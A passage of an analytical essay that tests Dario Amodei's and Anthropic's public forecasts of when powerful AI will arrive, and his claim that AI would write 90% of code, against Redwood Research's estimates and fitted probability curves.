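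Patel suspected a different inconsistency, between Amodei's words and Anthropic's spending. He asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if a country of geniuses was one to three years away. Amodei answered that companies have to commit to data centers a year or two ahead, and that one that overestimates its revenue growth could go bankrupt. He thought the revenue might arrive a year or two after the technology, or even five, though he doubted it would take that long. This is a good answer, because the spending is consistent with a 50% hunch, though it would be strange for someone who was certain of both powerful AI and trillions in revenue by 2027.

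### Do the earlier claims still fit?

The October 2024 essay is compatible with nearly everything that came later, because it only gave 2026 as an early possibility. The curves above give a probability of 5% to 31% by the end of 2026, which fits the loose phrase "as early as 2026". The January and February 2026 statements also agree, and February's 50% is the best available evidence of what Amodei meant by "a decent chance" in January.

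The March 2025 blog post is a harder test. Eleven months without powerful AI should have lowered the probability of arrival by July 2027, and the more probability the company had placed on those months, the more it should have fallen. In the next table, the lower figure in each range assumes a constant hazard, and the higher figure assumes a lognormal curve with $\sigma = 0.5$, which puts less probability on the early months.

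| Chance by July 2027, as of March 2025 | After eleven months without arrival |
|---|---|
| 25%, if the company meant "could" | 16–25% |
| 50%, Redwood Research's reading | 34–48% |
| 70%, a stronger reading of "expect" | 51–67% |

The February curves give 14–41% for the same date. If "we expect" meant 70%, the fact that powerful AI hadn't arrived by February can't explain the difference by itself. A fall from 70% to even 41% would have required about a 49% chance of arrival before mid-February 2026, which is far too high for a forecast of "late 2026 or early 2027". If it meant 50%, the two statements agree if Amodei's hunch meant a median of two years, but not if it meant three. If it meant 25%, they agree easily.

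The company's statement about the current administration is also slightly stronger than Amodei's later numbers. If it gave powerful AI an 80% chance of arriving by January 2029, with very little of that probability in the first year, the chance would still be close to 80% in February 2026. Most of the curves for Amodei's numbers give 49–66% by the same deadline, and the steep one gives 75%.

Some of this gap may exist because the two statements come from different speakers. A company's submission to the government is written jointly and meant to persuade, while the interview gives one person's unscripted answers. Redwood Research knew of only two people at Anthropic who expected powerful AI this soon, Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark.

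### A horizon that moves with the calendar

The dates give some support to the suspicion that Amodei's forecasts never get closer. In October 2024 the earliest date was about 15 months away. In March 2025 the expected window was about 19 to 28 months away. In early 2026 powerful AI was still forecast to be one to two years away, or one to three. The January essay presents "1–2 years" as something Amodei had already written in 2024, but that window would have ended in October 2026 if counted from October 2024, and ends in January 2028 if counted from January 2026.

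The 2023 forecast makes the pattern look longer than it is. That forecast was about conversation, and by Patel's account it came true on time. The statements about powerful AI span only 16 months, from October 2024 to February 2026. An earliest plausible date also has to move once it has passed, and Amodei told Patel that he wouldn't be surprised if "2026, maybe 2027" was off by a year or two. He thinks AI has advanced about as fast as he expected, give or take a year or two.

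The fitted curves support the defenders on coherence. A 50% chance within three years and 90% within ten almost exactly match a constant hazard of 21% a year, since halving the chance of no arrival every three years leaves 9.9% after ten. With a constant hazard, the median wait stays at three years until powerful AI arrives, so repeating "three years" is coherent. This view gave a 73% chance of sixteen months passing without powerful AI, so the wait so far is only weak evidence against it. The critics' case will be much stronger if Amodei gives the same answer in February 2029.

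But "as early as 2026, though it could take much longer" is consistent with any arrival date after 2025, so it deserves little credit if it turns out to be right. "We expect" is the better claim to test because it could turn out to be wrong. The company can't fairly use the firm claim to urge governments to act and then fall back on the hedged one if July 2027 passes without powerful AI.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

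In March 2025 Amodei forecast that within three to six months AI would be writing "90 percent of the code". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the first forecast a little over seven months later. Whether that forecast came true depends almost entirely on which code is counted.

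| Code that counts | AI's share, as Redwood Research estimated it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All professional programming | no figure, but well short of the forecast | false |
| Code merged into Anthropic's shared codebases | about 50% | false |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that run once | probably closer to 90% than to 50% | arguable |
| Merged code on a minority of Anthropic's teams | about 90% | true |

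The estimates come partly from private conversations, so outsiders can't check them. Redwood Research considers merged code the most natural measure and concludes that the forecast was probably false even for Anthropic alone.

In an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, Amodei called the forecast "absolutely true" within Anthropic and at several companies it works with. When Benioff asked whether this meant all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true of many teams but "not uniformly". Journalists mostly reported the first answer. In February 2026 he told Patel that it had happened "at least at some places".

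The original sentence is ambiguous because "the code" could be anyone's. An ordinary listener would probably have understood it as most code everywhere, and on that reading the forecast clearly failed. The narrower readings appeared only after people began asking whether the forecast had come true. Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei's reluctance to admit the miss than by the miss itself, and worries that the same will happen with powerful AI. But it also thinks people often misread him. Many took the "may" in his twelve-month remark to mean that he expected it.

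Amodei's better defense is that people mistook a small claim for a large one. He told Patel that 90% of code is "a very weak criterion" and listed stronger ones: all code, 90% of a software engineer's tasks, all of those tasks, and 90% less demand for engineers. People had thought he meant the last of these. The claims do differ, because AI can easily produce many lines of low-value code. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code. In February, Amodei put the total speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15–20%.

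This is only modest evidence against Amodei's forecasts. Redwood Research interprets "three to six months" as a median of 4.5 months and about a 65% chance within six, so a calibrated speaker would miss such a forecast about a third of the time. Redwood estimates that its own view beat Amodei's by "a little over 1 bit", a likelihood ratio of slightly more than two to one. The estimate is approximate because Redwood hadn't written down a full distribution beforehand.

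Redwood Research expected the milestone to take 9 to 15 months, two to three times Amodei's median. An investor who thought that delay was typical could double the time scale of Amodei's powerful AI curves, which would lower the chance of powerful AI by July 2027 from 14–41% to 2–27%. But one missed forecast about code is weak evidence for so large a correction, especially since the 2023 forecast about conversation seems to have been right. The adjusted range is useful mainly for checking decisions that depend on powerful AI arriving very soon.

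### What the record cannot settle

The table of statements ends in February 2026, so it can't show whether Amodei has changed his mind since. It also doesn't show whether he has a settled distribution. In one conversation he gave 90%, 95% and 99% for the same ten-year period, which suggests that he was putting numbers on a strong feeling as he spoke.

The probability Anthropic meant by "we expect" will also stay unknown unless the company states it, which limits what we can learn in July 2027. If powerful AI hasn't arrived by then, the result will favor Redwood Research's 6% forecast over a 50% forecast by less than two to one, because they gave that outcome probabilities of 94% and 50%. If it has arrived, the result will favor the 50% forecast by about eight to one. If Anthropic meant 25%, non-arrival would favor Redwood's forecast by even less.

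Amodei's motives are harder still to judge. Anthropic gains if investors and governments believe that powerful AI is close, and Redwood Research points out that he has an incentive to make progress look fast. He could still believe what he says. Someone who expected powerful AI within a few years might well start a company to build it and then warn the government that it was coming.
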